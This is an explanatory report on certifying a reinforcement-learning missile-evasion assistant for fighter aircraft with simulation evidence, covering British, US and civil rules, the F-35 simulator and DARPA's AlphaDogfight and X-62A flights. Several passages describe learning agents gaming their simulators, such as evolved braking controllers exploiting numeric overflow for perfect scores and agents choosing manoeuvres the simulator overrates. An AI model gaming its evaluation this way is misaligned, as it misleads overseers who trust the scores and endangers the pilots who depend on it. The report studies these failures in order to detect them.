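2. Write a Military Certification Review Item, a document in which the applicant and the MAA settle a matter that needs special agreement. Each simulation needs one, although a group of simulations developed in the same way can share it.
3. In the certification programme, identify the simulation's results as a means of compliance and list the documents that will support them. This happens in the third phase.
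4. Include those documents in the Type Certification Exposition, the package of evidence that the applicant submits in the fourth phase.

The review item protects the applicant from finding out at the end that the MAA considers the simulator unsuitable. It also shows both sides how uncertain the results will be while there is still time to add flights or change the design. But it covers only how the applicant develops and assures the simulation. If the assistant breaks the height floor in the agreed simulator, the requirement is still unmet.

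The exposition must also describe any difficulty during the demonstration that may appreciably affect safety, and the applicant must declare that no known feature makes the aircraft unsafe for its intended use. The applicant would probably have to include a simulated engagement in which the agent flew into a hillside, even if the team had since retrained the agent.

If the evidence depends on a model's continuing performance in service, the applicant must also plan how to keep assuring the model. The MAA's example is a digital twin, a model that represents a particular aircraft and helps monitor its condition. The same reasoning would apply if a developer kept revising the missile model as new intelligence arrived and relied on it to clear each update of the agent.

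### The NASA standard behind the matrix

The British annex uses NASA-STD-7009A, which NASA approved in 2016 and replaced in March 2024 with revision B, the NASA *Standard for Models and Simulations* (2024). The MAA's collection of May 2026 still cites revision A. The MAA accepts other standards if the applicant can justify how they have been adapted, so an applicant could propose revision B, but the review item should specify which revision applies.

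According to Validas' *What Is NASA-STD-7009B?*, a page by a company that sells services in this field, the standard contains 43 mandatory requirements, which users can tailor to the risk. It also has scales for rating the simulation and the process behind it, from 0 (insufficient evidence) to 4. For validation, level 4 means that all of the simulation's outputs compare well with data from the real system across its full operating range.

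Parts of the same combat simulation can score very differently on these scales. A developer with an instrumented fighter could work towards a high validation score for the aircraft model. The missile model would score much lower if nobody had measured the real missile in flight, and averaging the two scores would hide this. The claim about the height floor depends mainly on the aircraft model, but the claim that the manoeuvre defeats the missile depends on both models, so the missile model's score limits how strong that second claim can be.

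NASA (2025) revised a handbook in September 2025, adding guidance on applying the simulation standard to AI models. This guidance would be useful for a learned model used as a simulation, such as a neural network that approximates a slow aerodynamic calculation. But the agent in a combat assistant is the thing under test, and a standard for simulations does not by itself provide a way to approve it.

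### Accreditation in the United States

The American defence department assesses simulations through verification, validation and accreditation. Verification checks that developers have built the simulation as they specified, and validation checks how closely it matches the real world for its intended use. Accreditation is the official decision that the simulation may be used for a stated purpose. DoDI 5000.61 sets out the department's general policy, and a companion standard, MIL-STD-3022, provides templates for an accreditation plan, a verification and validation plan, and a report on each.

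Accreditation covers a simulator only for a specific purpose. If a test organisation accredits a simulator for comparing evasive manoeuvres, that does not cover using it to show that the assistant respects its height floor. The British rule expresses the same principle in the phrase "appropriate for their intended use". The American process ends in a formal decision about the simulation, whereas in Britain the applicant agrees a review item and then presents the simulation's results as evidence for particular requirements.

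DoDM 5000.102, a manual issued in December 2024, covers the accreditation of simulations for operational and live-fire testing. Operational tests examine whether a system works in the hands of its users under realistic conditions, and live-fire tests examine how well it survives or causes damage. For the missile-evasion assistant, these tests would mainly examine whether it does its job and helps crews survive. An airworthiness authority would still have to decide whether the same simulations show that the assistant is safe to fly, and it would not be bound by their accreditation for operational testing.

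### How civil rules grade the credit

In the European project on certifying helicopters by simulation, Padfield and colleagues grade credit on a scale from de-risking to full credit. In the British matrix, full credit corresponds roughly to controlling influence, partial credit to significant or moderate influence, and de-risking to negligible influence. For the height floor, where the consequence is catastrophic, full credit would mean Level A, partial credit Level A or B, and de-risking Level C.

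The civil work also gives more attention to whether the simulation's predictions fall within the range of the test data. The validation domain is the set of conditions in which engineers have compared the simulation with measurements. Predictions outside it extend a trend that may not continue, rather than filling gaps between known points. A team that validated its aircraft model on flights above 10,000 feet would need a further argument before claiming credit for simulated evasion at 500 feet. The British matrix has no separate axis for this, so the applicant has to address it when characterising the simulation's uncertainty.

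SAE, an engineering standards body, published the SAE *Recommended Practice for Using Modeling and Simulation for Certification* (2025) mainly for advanced air mobility aircraft, such as electric air taxis, but applicants may use it for other types. The document states that a qualified training simulator still needs enough supporting evidence for the particular requirement it is meant to help prove. This matters to an air force that already owns good fighter simulators, because qualification shows that a device meets a set standard for training, and a device can train pilots well with a missile model that nobody has compared with a real missile.

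### What the AI guidance adds

The rules on simulation assume that engineers know how to assess the system under test. For learned agents, the Military Aviation Authority (MAA) has published separate guidance, *Use of Artificial Intelligence within Systems and Equipment* (2025). It covers AI that influences an aircraft's flight path, propulsion or safety features, which clearly includes an assistant's flying mode. It probably also covers the advisory mode, because it mentions decision-support tools and a recommended turn influences the flight path if the pilot follows it.

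In the notice, the MAA asks the applicant to agree a review item for the AI. The missile-evasion assistant would therefore need agreement on both its simulator and its agent. For early uses, the MAA recommends suitable training methods, such as supervised learning on large, high-quality datasets. It also recommends that the trained model stay fixed in service and operate only within defined conditions. A combat agent can meet the last two recommendations if its developers freeze it before certification, but reinforcement learning differs from the MAA's example of supervised learning.

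Developers can also reduce how much depends on the agent. The MAA suggests using a safety monitor, built by traditional methods, to limit the behaviour of the whole system. The differences between AI and ordinary software may create risks that are hard to quantify, and the MAA says it cannot yet give fixed instructions for resolving them "without architectural mitigation" such as a monitor. The MAA also does not accept extensive testing as a substitute for disciplined development, because nobody can test every foreseeable condition.

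All of this is advice. The Military Aviation Authority's *MAA regulatory notices (RN)* (2014), a web page last updated in August 2026, states that the notices it lists are not regulatory requirements. The binding duties still come from the general certification rules and RA 5812.

### Why reinforcement learning does not fit

The civil standards body SAE and its European counterpart, EUROCAE, have been writing a joint process standard for AI in aviation, known as ED-324 in Europe and ARP6983 in the United States. It was still in development when the MAA listed it as useful guidance in October 2025. The committee planned to limit the first issue to offline supervised learning, in which developers train a model on labelled examples before the system enters service. That scope would exclude agents trained by reinforcement learning, even those that developers freeze before the first flight.

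*Recommendations on Evidence and Process for Certification of Learning-enabled Components* (Agogino, Brat and colleagues, 2024) draws a similar boundary. This NASA report, written to inform the American civil regulator and the standards committees, concentrates on neural networks that developers train offline on labelled data and then leave unchanged. It does not cover reinforcement learning or determine how much evidence would be sufficient. For the systems it covers, it calls for evidence about the requirements, the data, the model's performance and design, and how engineers built the model into the aircraft. The data must be representative, relevant, complete and accurate.

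A combat agent learns from engagements that the simulator generates, not from a fixed set of labelled examples, and its own actions determine which situations it meets next. Some of the recommended evidence would still apply, including clear requirements and tests of how the frozen network responds to disturbed inputs. But the data requirements would have to apply to the simulator instead. A reviewer would ask whether the simulated engagements represent the intended combat conditions, whether training covered the rare ones, and whether the reward matched what the pilot needs.

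Training a second network to copy the agent's choices would not by itself solve the problem, although it is technically supervised learning on a dataset that an auditor could inspect. Agogino and colleagues describe labelled data as correct examples of the function that the model should learn, and the agent's choices are correct only if the original training produced a good agent. If the first agent learned to exploit a flaw in the simulated missile, the copy would learn to do the same, even if the dataset was well documented.

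### European guidance and military aircraft

The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) published the second issue of its concept paper on machine learning in March 2024. It covers systems that assist people (Level 1) and systems that work in a team with them (Level 2). The missile-evasion assistant's advisory mode would probably be Level 1 and its flying mode Level 2. In November 2025 the agency opened a consultation on more detailed specifications for trustworthy AI.

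None of this is binding for combat aircraft, because Regulation (EU) 2018/1139, which defines EASA's powers, excludes aircraft while they carry out military activities. A military authority can still use the material, and the MAA suggests it to applicants who are preparing a review item. It is then binding only as far as the applicant and the authority agree.

The military can borrow only so much from civil guidance, which does not deal with an enemy. In her thesis, *Towards a Regulatory Framework for the Certification of AI/ML-based Airborne Systems*, Capdevila Llompart (2023) argues that military efforts to update the rules have lagged behind civil ones. She points out that military systems must also deal with evasive manoeuvres, target identification and weapons. The thesis includes a proposal for a NATO standard, but its worked example is a system that guides air-to-air refuelling, in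 which both aircraft cooperate.

### American guidance on AI

The US Air Force's airworthiness advisory *Using AI/Complex Functions to Support Safety Critical Functionality* (October 2022) describes what programme offices should expect when they adapt their certification requirements for AI in safety-critical functions. It concentrates on the computer and software section of MIL-HDBK-516C, the US military's handbook of airworthiness criteria, and notes that an AI function may affect other sections too. Like the British notice, it fits AI into an existing framework.

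The defence department published DoDM 5000.101, its manual on testing AI-enabled and autonomous systems, in December 2024 alongside its manual on accrediting simulations. DoDM 5000.101 also concerns operational and live-fire testing. An American developer therefore has guidance on accrediting a simulator, testing an AI-enabled system and adapting airworthiness criteria, but has to combine it into a single argument for certification credit.

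### A low-criticality military case

In 2025, Sridhar and colleagues worked through a military example, their Air Sight system, which uses an image-recognition network called YOLOv8 to identify military and civilian vehicles from a surveillance aircraft. DO-178C, the civil standard for airborne software, grades software by the effect of its failure. They treated Air Sight as Level D, which means that a failure would have only a minor effect on the aircraft. This is different from Level D in the British simulation matrix. They also assumed that developers train the network offline and do not change it in flight.

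The team scored Air Sight on four groups of activities and combined the scores using weights:

| Activity | Score out of 100 | Weight |
|---|---|---|
| Development | 78.2 | 0.30 |
| Verification and validation | 90.0 | 0.35 |
| Quality assurance | 52.5 | 0.20 |
| Configuration management | 61.5 | 0.15 |
| Overall | 74.7 | |

A score of 74.7 means "moderate assurance" on the team's own scale. The team concluded that Air Sight meets the criteria for Level D but does not name an authority that approved it. The case therefore shows how a developer might organise evidence, but not that a regulator would accept it.

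The weighted average can hide poor results in one area behind good results in another. Air Sight scored 95 for model performance but 52 for usability, because operators found its decisions hard to interpret in complex, fast-changing scenes. A combat pilot would face the same difficulty with far less time. Under the British procedure, a high score elsewhere would not excuse an unmet requirement, and the applicant would need the MAA to accept a safe alternative to it.

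The example is also much easier than missile evasion. Sridhar and colleagues had labelled pictures of vehicles, so they could count the network's mistakes. When they added random noise to the images to imitate poor sensor data, the network had 79 per cent precision (the share of its detections that were right) and 75 per cent recall (the share of vehicles it found). That may be acceptable when a mistake has a minor effect on the aircraft and an operator can look again. A missile-evasion agent has no agreed set of right answers to be checked against, and one mistake may kill the pilot.

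### When no standard fits

No public British, American or European rule appears to set out how to certify a combat agent trained by reinforcement learning, or how accurate the simulator used to train and test it must be. Rules on threat models and synthetic data, discussed in a later section, do not cover either point, so the applicant and the authority have to work out an approach for each case.

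The Military Aviation Authority can add special conditions for novel features, and it may accept an alternative when an applicant cannot meet a requirement as written. The applicant must show either that compensating factors provide an equivalent level of safety or that the design meets the essential requirements for airworthiness in another way. A monitor that enforces a minimum height might be one compensating factor. The authority can also put a time limit on its acceptance, so that the applicant has to demonstrate full compliance later.

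For these negotiations, the AI notice suggests comparing the new system with the existing method it supplements or replaces, including human decision-making. The applicant should check whether the existing performance targets are still acceptable. If they are, showing that the new system is at least as good overall may be enough. For missile evasion, the existing method is a trained pilot with a warning receiver and a few seconds to act. The comparison could justify a moderate target for choosing the manoeuvre, but it requires an estimate of how often pilots survive without the assistant, and much of the evidence for that estimate would also have to come from simulation.

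## How is a simulator shown to be fit for a particular claim?

Approval for training does not show that a simulator is accurate enough to support a particular claim about the assistant. A developer who is short of time and wants to use an existing training simulator as evidence still needs to show that its errors are small enough in the conditions relevant to that claim.

### What a training qualification covers

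Civil aviation's detailed public rules on training simulators don't govern fighter simulators, but they show what this kind of approval involves. The European Commission's 2026 amendment to Europe's aircrew rules defines a flight simulation training device as one for "pilot training, testing and checking". The central document in qualifying such a device is the qualification test guide. *Airplane Flight Simulator Training Devices*, from Jordan's aviation regulator, CARC, defines the guide as a document designed to show that the device's performance and handling agree "within prescribed limits" with the aeroplane's. EASA's *CS-FSTD(A)*, the current European standard for aeroplane simulators, has an appendix of tolerances for these tests.

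Qualification therefore involves comparing the simulator with a real aircraft, and an applicant may be able to reuse some of the data. But regulators choose the tests to suit what pilots need to practise. In 2016 the American regulator, the FAA, issued *Flight Simulation Training Device Qualification Standards for Extended Envelope and Adverse Weather*, which introduced or improved standards for full stalls, recovery from unusual attitudes, icing, gusting crosswinds and bounced landings. Until then, a simulator could be fully qualified without meeting the new standards for a full stall, so an engineer who used one to study stalls would have been relying on a part of the model that the qualification did not cover.

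European rules are becoming more specific about what each flight simulation training device can do. EASA's *CS-FSTD* (2026), published in July, is part of a new framework that AFM.aero's *EASA Introduces Capability-Based FSTD Qualification Framework in 2026* (2026) says will apply from 30 April 2028. Each device will have a "capability signature" instead of a fixed level. EASA's proposal explained that training providers will work out which features and how much fidelity a training task requires, then choose a device that offers at least that much. This is close to the principle behind certification evidence, because providers judge the simulator against a stated use, although that use is still a task that a pilot has to learn.

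A trainee can also unlearn a simulator's mistakes later, with an instructor or in the real aircraft, but an authority that grants credit for a simulated result may have no chance to correct them before the assistant enters service. Training and certification also depend on different parts of the simulator. A pilot needs a convincing outside view and realistic forces on the stick, but an agent that takes numerical inputs uses neither. A small error in drag that no pilot would notice could determine whether the agent's manoeuvre works.

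### Working back from the claim

Validation for certification starts with the intended use. The claim "the simulator represents an F-16" is too vague to check. A usable claim for the missile-evasion assistant might be that an aircraft entering a level 6 g turn at 280 metres a second, with the afterburner off, is still flying at 225 metres a second or more after ten seconds of turning. It would then have enough speed to turn again if a second missile arrived.

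The team next needs a quantity to compare. Pilots trade height for speed and back again, so engineers often combine the two in a single measure called energy height:

E = h + V²/2g

where h is height, V is speed and g is the acceleration due to gravity. A hard turn increases drag, and if drag exceeds thrust the aircraft loses energy height. In a level turn h stays the same, so the whole loss appears as speed. Falling from 280 to 225 metres a second costs about 1,415 metres of energy height, which is the most the aircraft can lose without breaking the claim.

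The claim also determines the tolerance. Suppose the simulated aircraft finishes the turn at 240 metres a second and has lost 1,060 metres of energy height. That leaves a margin of about 355 metres. The team might allow a third of it, roughly 120 metres, for errors in the aircraft model, and keep the rest for gusts, extra weight and variations in how the turn is flown. The team should agree the 120-metre tolerance with the authority before anyone sees the flight data.

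The reference data have to come from an aircraft like the one in the claim, with the same engine and the same load under the wings. The team should also check the model against different flights from the ones used to adjust it. If a drag table has been tuned to match ten turns, its agreement with those turns is little evidence that it will match others.

### An F-16 model compared with flight data

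Suppose the team now flies the turn in an instrumented F-16. The figures below are invented, but the arithmetic is the same for real ones.

| After ten seconds at 6 g | Simulation | Flight | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Speed | 240 m/s | 232 m/s | 3% |
| Change of heading | 128° | 130° | 2% |
| Energy height lost | 1,060 m | 1,250 m | 15% |

The turn rates agree closely. In a level turn the rate is g√(n² − 1)/V, where n is the load factor (6 in a 6 g turn) and V is the speed, so two aircraft that hold the same load factor at similar speeds turn at similar rates whatever their drag. A team that compared only turn rates would conclude that the model was excellent. The energy comparison shows that the simulated aircraft has too little drag or too much thrust, and the 190-metre error exceeds the 120-metre tolerance.

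The real aircraft still finished at 232 metres a second, so the claim was true on this flight even though the simulator failed the comparison. The failure still matters because the team wants to use the simulator for hundreds of entries that nobody will fly. If the simulated aircraft finished one of those at 230 metres a second, a similar error would put the real one below 225.

Measurements have errors too. The team may not know the fuel weight exactly, the wind may have shifted during the turn, and the speed sensor has its own inaccuracy. If these uncertainties are independent, engineers combine them as the square root of the sum of their squares. With 60 metres from weight and wind and 40 from the sensors, the combined uncertainty is

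√(60² + 40²) ≈ 72 metres

and a 95 per cent range is about twice that, or 144 metres either way. A 190-metre difference is therefore too large to dismiss as measurement error. But 144 is also more than the tolerance, so even perfect agreement on a single flight would not have shown that the model was accurate to within 120 metres. If the errors vary independently from flight to flight, averaging nine turns cuts the range to 48 metres. Averaging does nothing for an error that all nine share, such as a badly calibrated sensor.

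Sensitivity analysis measures how much an error in the model affects the claim. The team could raise the simulated drag by 5, 10 and 15 per cent and rerun every entry. If the aircraft keeps 225 metres a second in all of them, the applicant can argue that the drag error is tolerable and propose a wider tolerance for the next comparison. If a 5 per cent increase makes a tenth of the entries fail, the team has to correct the model and check it against fresh flights. The analysis also shows which measurements are worth paying for, because an input that hardly changes the result does not need a precise value.

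Cook describes a Northrop Grumman proposal to summarise all this in nine validation levels, which reflect the quality of the data, how widely the stakeholders have reviewed the model and how well its developers have quantified its uncertainty. A model would need level 8 before an applicant could use it for certification by analysis, in which modelling and simulation replace flight tests. Such a scale could help an authority compare models, but it could not show that a model was accurate enough for the second missile, because that depends on the margin in the particular claim.

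### Outside the checked region

These comparisons hold only inside the validation domain. For a fighter, the team has to set the domain's limits in speed, height, weight, the load under the wings and the angle of attack (the angle at which the wing meets the air).

Suppose the reference flights covered angles of attack up to 12 degrees, and the simulator's lift table simply continues in a straight line beyond that. On a real wing, lift grows more slowly at high angles because the airflow starts to separate from the surface. If the agent pulls to 18 degrees and the simulated wing produces a seventh too much lift, an aircraft that could really pull 7 g will pull 8 g in the simulator. The radius of a level turn is

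r = V² / (g√(n² − 1))

so at 235 metres a second it shrinks from about 810 metres to about 710. The agent escapes the simulated missile by using 100 metres of turning room that the real aircraft does not have. Nothing in the simulation marks the moment when this happens. The display looks the same and the run ends in a recorded success.

Checking each quantity separately can miss such gaps. The team may have tested high speeds and heavy loads, but never a heavy load at high speed. If it tracks six quantities and divides each into five bands, there are 5⁶, or 15,625, combinations. If each of 100 test points passes through ten different combinations, the campaign covers at most 1,000 of them, about 6 per cent. Many of the others are physically impossible or irrelevant to the claim, but the applicant has to show which.

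The region also includes failures. Cook points out that engineers have concentrated on modelling aircraft that work normally, although many airworthiness standards concern what happens after something breaks. A missile-evasion assistant may have to act just after a first missile has damaged the engine. An aircraft model validated only on healthy aircraft does not directly support a claim about that situation.

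### The F-35's Joint Simulation Environment

The US armed forces spent eight years getting a combat simulator accepted as test evidence for the F-35. In the Joint Simulation Environment (JSE), pilots sit in cockpits at Naval Air Station Patuxent River in Maryland and fly simulated missions, with F-35 software running inside the simulation. DOT&E, the Pentagon's operational test office, said in its fiscal 2020 report that it needed the simulator because test ranges could not reproduce modern enemy defences in realistic variety and numbers. The programme had only 16 emulators of modern air-defence radars. The test office considered the JSE the only place, apart from combat against a comparably armed enemy, where it could evaluate the F-35 adequately.

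In 2015 the F-35 programme office moved the simulation from Lockheed Martin to a government team, which expected to finish in 2017. According to DOT&E's fiscal 2021 report, *F-35 Joint Strike Fighter (JSF)*, the completion date then slipped by nearly a year every year because the team had underestimated the work of integrating and accrediting so many models. The Government Accountability Office, Congress's auditor, recorded in *F-35 Joint Strike Fighter* that the programme office determined in August 2020 that the simulator did not fully represent the F-35's capabilities. Three outside research institutes reviewed the project and concluded in May 2021 that it needed more money and more people.

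The engineers validated both the simulator's components and the whole system against F-35 flight-test data. By October 2022 the accrediting authority had rated 74 per cent of the component packages as likely to pass, according to DOT&E's *F-35 Joint Strike Fighter (JSF)* (2022). By then the team was concentrating on whether the models interacted correctly. Interactions need separate checks because a radar model and a jammer model can each match their own test data and still produce a false detection when they exchange signals.

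Even with the simulator, the programme needed flight tests. DOT&E warned in 2020 that without data from open-air tests, the JSE might misrepresent the F-35 and mislead commanders, buyers and Congress. Schmidt (2024), then the office's director, told a congressional committee that recordings from instrumented aircraft on the ranges remained essential for validating the JSE.

Those recordings can also be flawed. POGO's *F-35 Testing Report Reveals Problems with Production Decisions*, an analysis by a watchdog group, quotes the test office's finding that every F-35A sortie in the operational tests used an aircraft whose stealth did not meet the required standard. Public reports do not show whether engineers used those sorties to check the simulated aircraft's radar signature. If they did, they would have had to correct for the substandard stealth.

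### What the authorities accepted

On 1 September 2023 the F-35 Executive Committee accredited the JSE "with limitations" for the aircraft's initial operational tests. DOT&E's *F-35 Joint Strike Fighter (JSF)* (2023) reports 65 remaining deficiencies against the simulator's requirements, affecting the F-35 model, the simulated battlespace, and other threat and friendly models. DOT&E examined how the team had mitigated them, judged that the tests would be adequate, and approved the tests.

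The team had prepared for this decision by sorting the faults by their effect. In October 2022 it was focusing on those that would invalidate a trial, and had narrowed the list of faults it had to fix to two. An airworthiness authority could treat a simulator's known errors the same way, accepting those that do not affect the claim and refusing credit until the developers correct the rest.

Pilots flew 64 scored trials that month, using all three versions of the F-35:

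| Mission | Trials |
|---|---|
| Defence against enemy aircraft | 11 |
| Defence against cruise missiles | 22 |
| Combined attacks on aircraft, ground targets and air defences | 31 |

The 64 simulator trials finished on 21 September, according to AFOTEC, the US Air Force's operational test centre. They made up 42 per cent of all the mission trials. Schmidt said the rest of the evidence included 89 open-air missions and 75 live weapon events. This mix resembles partial credit on the scale for certification credit. The simulator supplied the dense modern defences that the ranges lacked, and DOT&E's *2024 Annual Report* (2024) says it made adequate testing of the F-35 possible.

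A late simulator puts pressure on an authority to accept it, because aircraft built before testing ends may need costly changes if the tests find faults. GAO's *F-35 Joint Strike Fighter* (2022) attributes much of the delay in approving full-rate production to problems with the simulator. Approval was by then more than ten years behind the original plan. The Pentagon kept buying aircraft while it waited, and by GAO's calculation would own a third of its planned F-35s before the decision. GAO's *F-35 Joint Strike Fighter* (2024) records that approval came in March 2024.

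Outsiders can't judge whether the accreditation was sound, because the full test report is classified, the copy that POGO obtained has its conclusions blacked out, and the annual reports don't specify the limitations. The trials tested only whether the F-35 could do its job and survive with human pilots in the cockpit. The JSE is therefore a stronger precedent for using simulation to show that a combat assistant works and is useful in combat than for using it to show that the assistant never endangers the aircraft.

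### Keeping the evidence current

Each new version of the F-35's software needs a matching aircraft model in the JSE, and each model needs its own validation. Engineers began integrating the model for the next round of trials in August 2024. According to DOT&E's *F-35 Joint Strike Fighter (JSF)* (2024), the programme aimed to have it working well enough for training late in fiscal 2025 and accredited for testing in fiscal 2026. On that schedule, pilots could train with the model for months before anyone could use it as test evidence.

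Both dates slipped. DOT&E's *F-35 Lightning II* report for fiscal 2025 puts the first working version in the last quarter of 2025 and formal accreditation early in fiscal 2027, which began on 1 October 2026. A second site at Nellis Air Force Base in Nevada was to open with up to 12 F-35 and 4 F-22 cockpits. It was to use the older F-35 model from the 2023 trials at first. The programme planned to have the new model accredited at both sites by the last quarter of fiscal 2027.

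The aircraft also change. The test office complained in the same report that none of the US services had measured the radar signature of any F-35 version in flight since the initial operational tests. If the stealth coatings wear, a model that matched the fleet in 2023 may gradually stop matching it. An applicant who relies on a simulator to clear updates to a combat assistant would face the same expense and the added problem that developers can retrain an agent much faster than a test force can collect new flight data.

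In 2020 the programme office put its training-systems branch in charge of the JSE. DOT&E, the test office, called the move "concerning" because the simulator still needed enough fidelity for scored tests. The same concern applies directly to reused training simulators.

### Why learning agents find a simulator's errors

The pilots in the JSE flew a limited number of missions and had habits from flying real aircraft. A learning agent lacks those habits, and its score can rise because of errors in the simulated physics as well as because of good tactics.

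A simulator that is accurate on average may still be a poor test of an agent. Suppose 1,000 possible manoeuvres would each make a real missile miss by 20 metres, and the simulator's errors in miss distance are independent and normally distributed, with a mean of zero and a standard deviation of 10 metres. A team that checks a random sample of manoeuvres against reality will find an average error close to zero and may declare the simulator unbiased. But the agent picks the manoeuvre with the largest simulated miss. The largest of 1,000 such errors is, on average, about 3.2 standard deviations above the mean, so the simulated miss for the chosen manoeuvre will be about 52 metres, which overstates the real miss by 32 metres.

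The size of the effect will differ in practice because real simulator errors are not independent and real manoeuvres are not equally good. But whenever the agent chooses manoeuvres by simulated score, it will still tend to choose those that the simulator scores too highly. More training gives the algorithm more chances to find them.

In the 1990s the Swedish researcher Robert Feldt used genetic programming, which repeatedly alters programs and selects the best, to produce controllers for a system that brakes landing aircraft. Some of the evolved programs applied forces so large that their values overflowed in the simulator, which recorded them as almost zero. These programs earned perfect scores for landings that would have wrecked the aircraft. No human operator would have tried such a braking force, so ordinary use of the simulator would probably not have exposed the fault. Genetic programming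 differs from reinforcement learning, but both reward a high score regardless of how the program earned it.

An engineer who looks at the forces can easily recognise an overflow, but a lift table that slightly overstates lift is much harder to spot because the resulting manoeuvre may look like skilful flying. An agent can also reverse the stick many times a second, faster than any pilot would, and so depend on how the simulator models the delay in the control surfaces. Flights by human pilots would not have tested that part of the model in the same way.

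### Validating where the agent goes

The applicant therefore has to compare the agent's behaviour with the simulator's validation domain. The simulator can log speed, height, angle of attack, load and control movements at every step of every run. The applicant can then mark the steps that fall outside the validation domain and find the engagements whose outcome depended on them.

The share of time an agent spends outside validated conditions can be misleading. If it exceeds 12 degrees angle of attack for one second of a 50-second engagement, it has spent 98 per cent of the time within validated conditions, but it may have survived because of that second. A better test is to rerun each engagement with the doubtful physics made less favourable, for instance by holding lift constant beyond 12 degrees. If survival falls from 95 to 70 per cent, then survival in a quarter of the engagements depended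 on unvalidated physics.

The team can then fly the doubtful manoeuvres, starting at a safe height, and extend the validated region if the model proves accurate. It can also stop the agent from entering those conditions and retest it with the restriction in place, or withdraw the affected engagements from the evidence and make a narrower claim. Retraining the agent with varied lift and drag is weaker on its own, because it protects the agent only against errors the developers thought to include.

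Choosing reference flights from the agent's preferred manoeuvres also corrects the bias in the 1,000-manoeuvre example, because randomly chosen flights measure the simulator's average error rather than its error in the manoeuvres the agent selects. A second simulator, built by another team from separate data, can help to choose the reference flights. If the two simulators' predictions for a manoeuvre differ, at least one is wrong, and a test flight of that manoeuvre will be more informative than one where the predictions match. Matching predictions are less conclusive, since both teams may have used the same wind-tunnel results.

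The team has to repeat the comparison each time it retrains the agent, even if the simulator has not changed. In the flying mode, the log covers everything the agent does with the aircraft. In the advisory mode, a pilot flies the recommended turn, perhaps late or less sharply, so the team has to check both the conditions the agent intended and those pilots reach when they follow the advice.

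## What happened when agents trained in simulation flew a real fighter?

Comparing an agent's manoeuvres with flight data requires letting it fly a real aircraft. Test pilots first let an agent fly a fighter in December 2022, and agents trained in simulation have since fought a crewed F-16, dodged simulated missiles and intercepted a live aircraft. The agent controlled the aircraft in nearly all of these flights, so the results are more relevant to a combat assistant's flying mode than to its advisory mode.

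### The AlphaDogfight Trials

DARPA's Air Combat Evolution (ACE) programme, which was behind many of the early flights, began in simulation. DARPA started with the dogfight, a close-range fight between aircraft. A finalist team explained in *Hierarchical Reinforcement Learning for Air Combat at DARPA's AlphaDogfight Trials* (2021) that pilots have to master basic dogfighting manoeuvres before they move on to harder missions. The dogfight also suits reinforcement learning because it is a closed problem with fixed rules.

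In a preliminary contest, the AlphaDogfight Trials, eight teams trained agents to fly a simulated F-16. *AlphaDogfight Trials* (DeMay, White and colleagues, 2022) describes how the Johns Hopkins Applied Physics Laboratory built the arena around JSBSim, an open-source flight simulator. The laboratory also supplied practice opponents. The simplest, "Zombie", flew straight and level at a fixed speed, and the best had learned by fighting earlier copies of itself.

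At the first event, in November 2019, the agents struggled just to fly the aircraft, according to Aviation Week's *DARPA*, a report on the final. By January, pilots could recognise basic fighter manoeuvres in the agents' flying. In August 2020 Heron Systems, a small company, beat Lockheed Martin by 16 kills to 4. Its agent, Falco, then faced a human pilot, call sign Banger, a graduate of the Air Force's weapons instructor course with more than 2,000 hours in the F-16. Falco won all five engagements in about ten minutes.

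Five wins against one pilot is a small sample. An agent that beat him only 55 per cent of the time would win five in a row about one time in 20. Heron had trained Falco for about five weeks, over billions of dogfights, against a league of 102 other agents. Training against many opponents stops an agent from depending on one opponent's habits, but it does not protect against errors in the simulated aircraft if every agent in the league flies in that same simulation.

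### What the simulated dogfight left out

Each agent always knew the exact position and movement of both aircraft, which DeMay and colleagues list among the contest's unrealistic features. A real fighter has to estimate where its opponent is from sensor data that is sometimes late or wrong. Banger's virtual-reality headset was intended to show him the same information the agent received, but he had to read it. He also flew from a chair that did not subject him to the g-forces of his turns.

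The simulation had no gun. An aircraft did damage by holding a cone 3,000 feet long and one degree wide on its opponent. Heron's lead developer, Benjamin Bell, told Aviation Week that this spared the agent from learning when to pull the trigger, for which the training data would have been very sparse. Shells from a real gun take about a second to travel 3,000 feet, so a pilot has to aim ahead of the target. The cone instead rewarded an agent for pointing the aircraft's nose accurately at the opponent, even for a fraction of a second, which Falco did extremely well.

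Training rules forbid real pilots from passing within 500 feet of each other or making gun attacks from nearly head-on. The simulation enforced neither rule, and both aircraft routinely broke them. Banger thought that years of obeying the rules had left him with habits that the agent exploited. The agent's advantage therefore came partly from tactics that a test team would not have allowed in the air.

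The most useful result for a missile-evasion assistant is that Heron's agents evidently got better at avoiding the simulated ground. In earlier rounds they flew below the minimum altitude in almost half of their defensive situations, and the company made this its main concern before the final. Banger saw an opportunity and took the last fight to low altitude. Falco stayed above the limit, though one low-altitude fight could not show how rare the fault had become.

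Bell credited part of the win to smooth control. Falco changed its commands about ten times a second, while many competitors seemed to change theirs 50 times a second. With smoother commands, it probably matters less how accurately a simulator models the control surfaces, but the trials used no real aircraft, so they couldn't check this.

### First flights on the X-62A

DARPA originally planned to fly the agents on small drones first, but it saved a year or more by going straight to the X-62A, a full-size fighter that carries a safety pilot. The aircraft made 12 flights with AI agents between 1 and 16 December 2022, according to the Air Force Research Laboratory, whose own autonomy programme shared the campaign. The laboratory's agents fought a simulated opponent beyond visual range. DARPA's agents flew dogfights against simulated aircraft, using software from EpiSci, PhysicsAI, Shield AI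 and the Johns Hopkins laboratory.

Lockheed Martin's *VISTA X-62 Advancing Autonomy and Changing the Face of Air Power* (2023) reports that AI flew the aircraft for more than 17 hours. If that total covers the same 12 flights, they averaged nearly an hour and a half each. But at least five agents shared that time, so each flew three or four hours on average.

ACE's programme manager, Lieutenant Colonel Ryan Hefron, said that the team had no major problems but did find "some differences compared to simulation-based results", which he considered normal when moving from simulation to flight. DARPA gave no examples or measurements of these differences. An official from the other programme said that flying the agents was critical to "validate the difference" between simulator and aircraft. Engineers on both programmes presumably made that comparison, but the announcements don't include the results.

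The Air Force Research Laboratory said that the flight data improved both the agents and the models of the aircraft. This is a sensible use of test flights, but an applicant for certification credit would need further flights to check the corrected models.

The X-62A may also have made the step from simulation easier. Its computers can make it handle like other aircraft, such as the MQ-20 drone, and for these tests they made it handle like an F-16. The agent therefore controlled the aircraft through software that imitates an F-16. If that software resembled the model used in training, the X-62A handled more like the simulated aircraft than an F-16 from an ordinary squadron would have.

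### Dogfights against a crewed F-16

DefenseScoop's *Pentagon takes AI dogfighting to next level in real-world flight tests* reports that ACE made 21 test flights between December 2022 and September 2023. The X-62A first flew against an F-16 with a human pilot in September 2023, so not all 21 flights were dogfights. The crews began with defensive manoeuvres, went on to attacks, and finished with nose-to-nose engagements in which the aircraft came within 2,000 feet of each other at 1,200 miles per hour.

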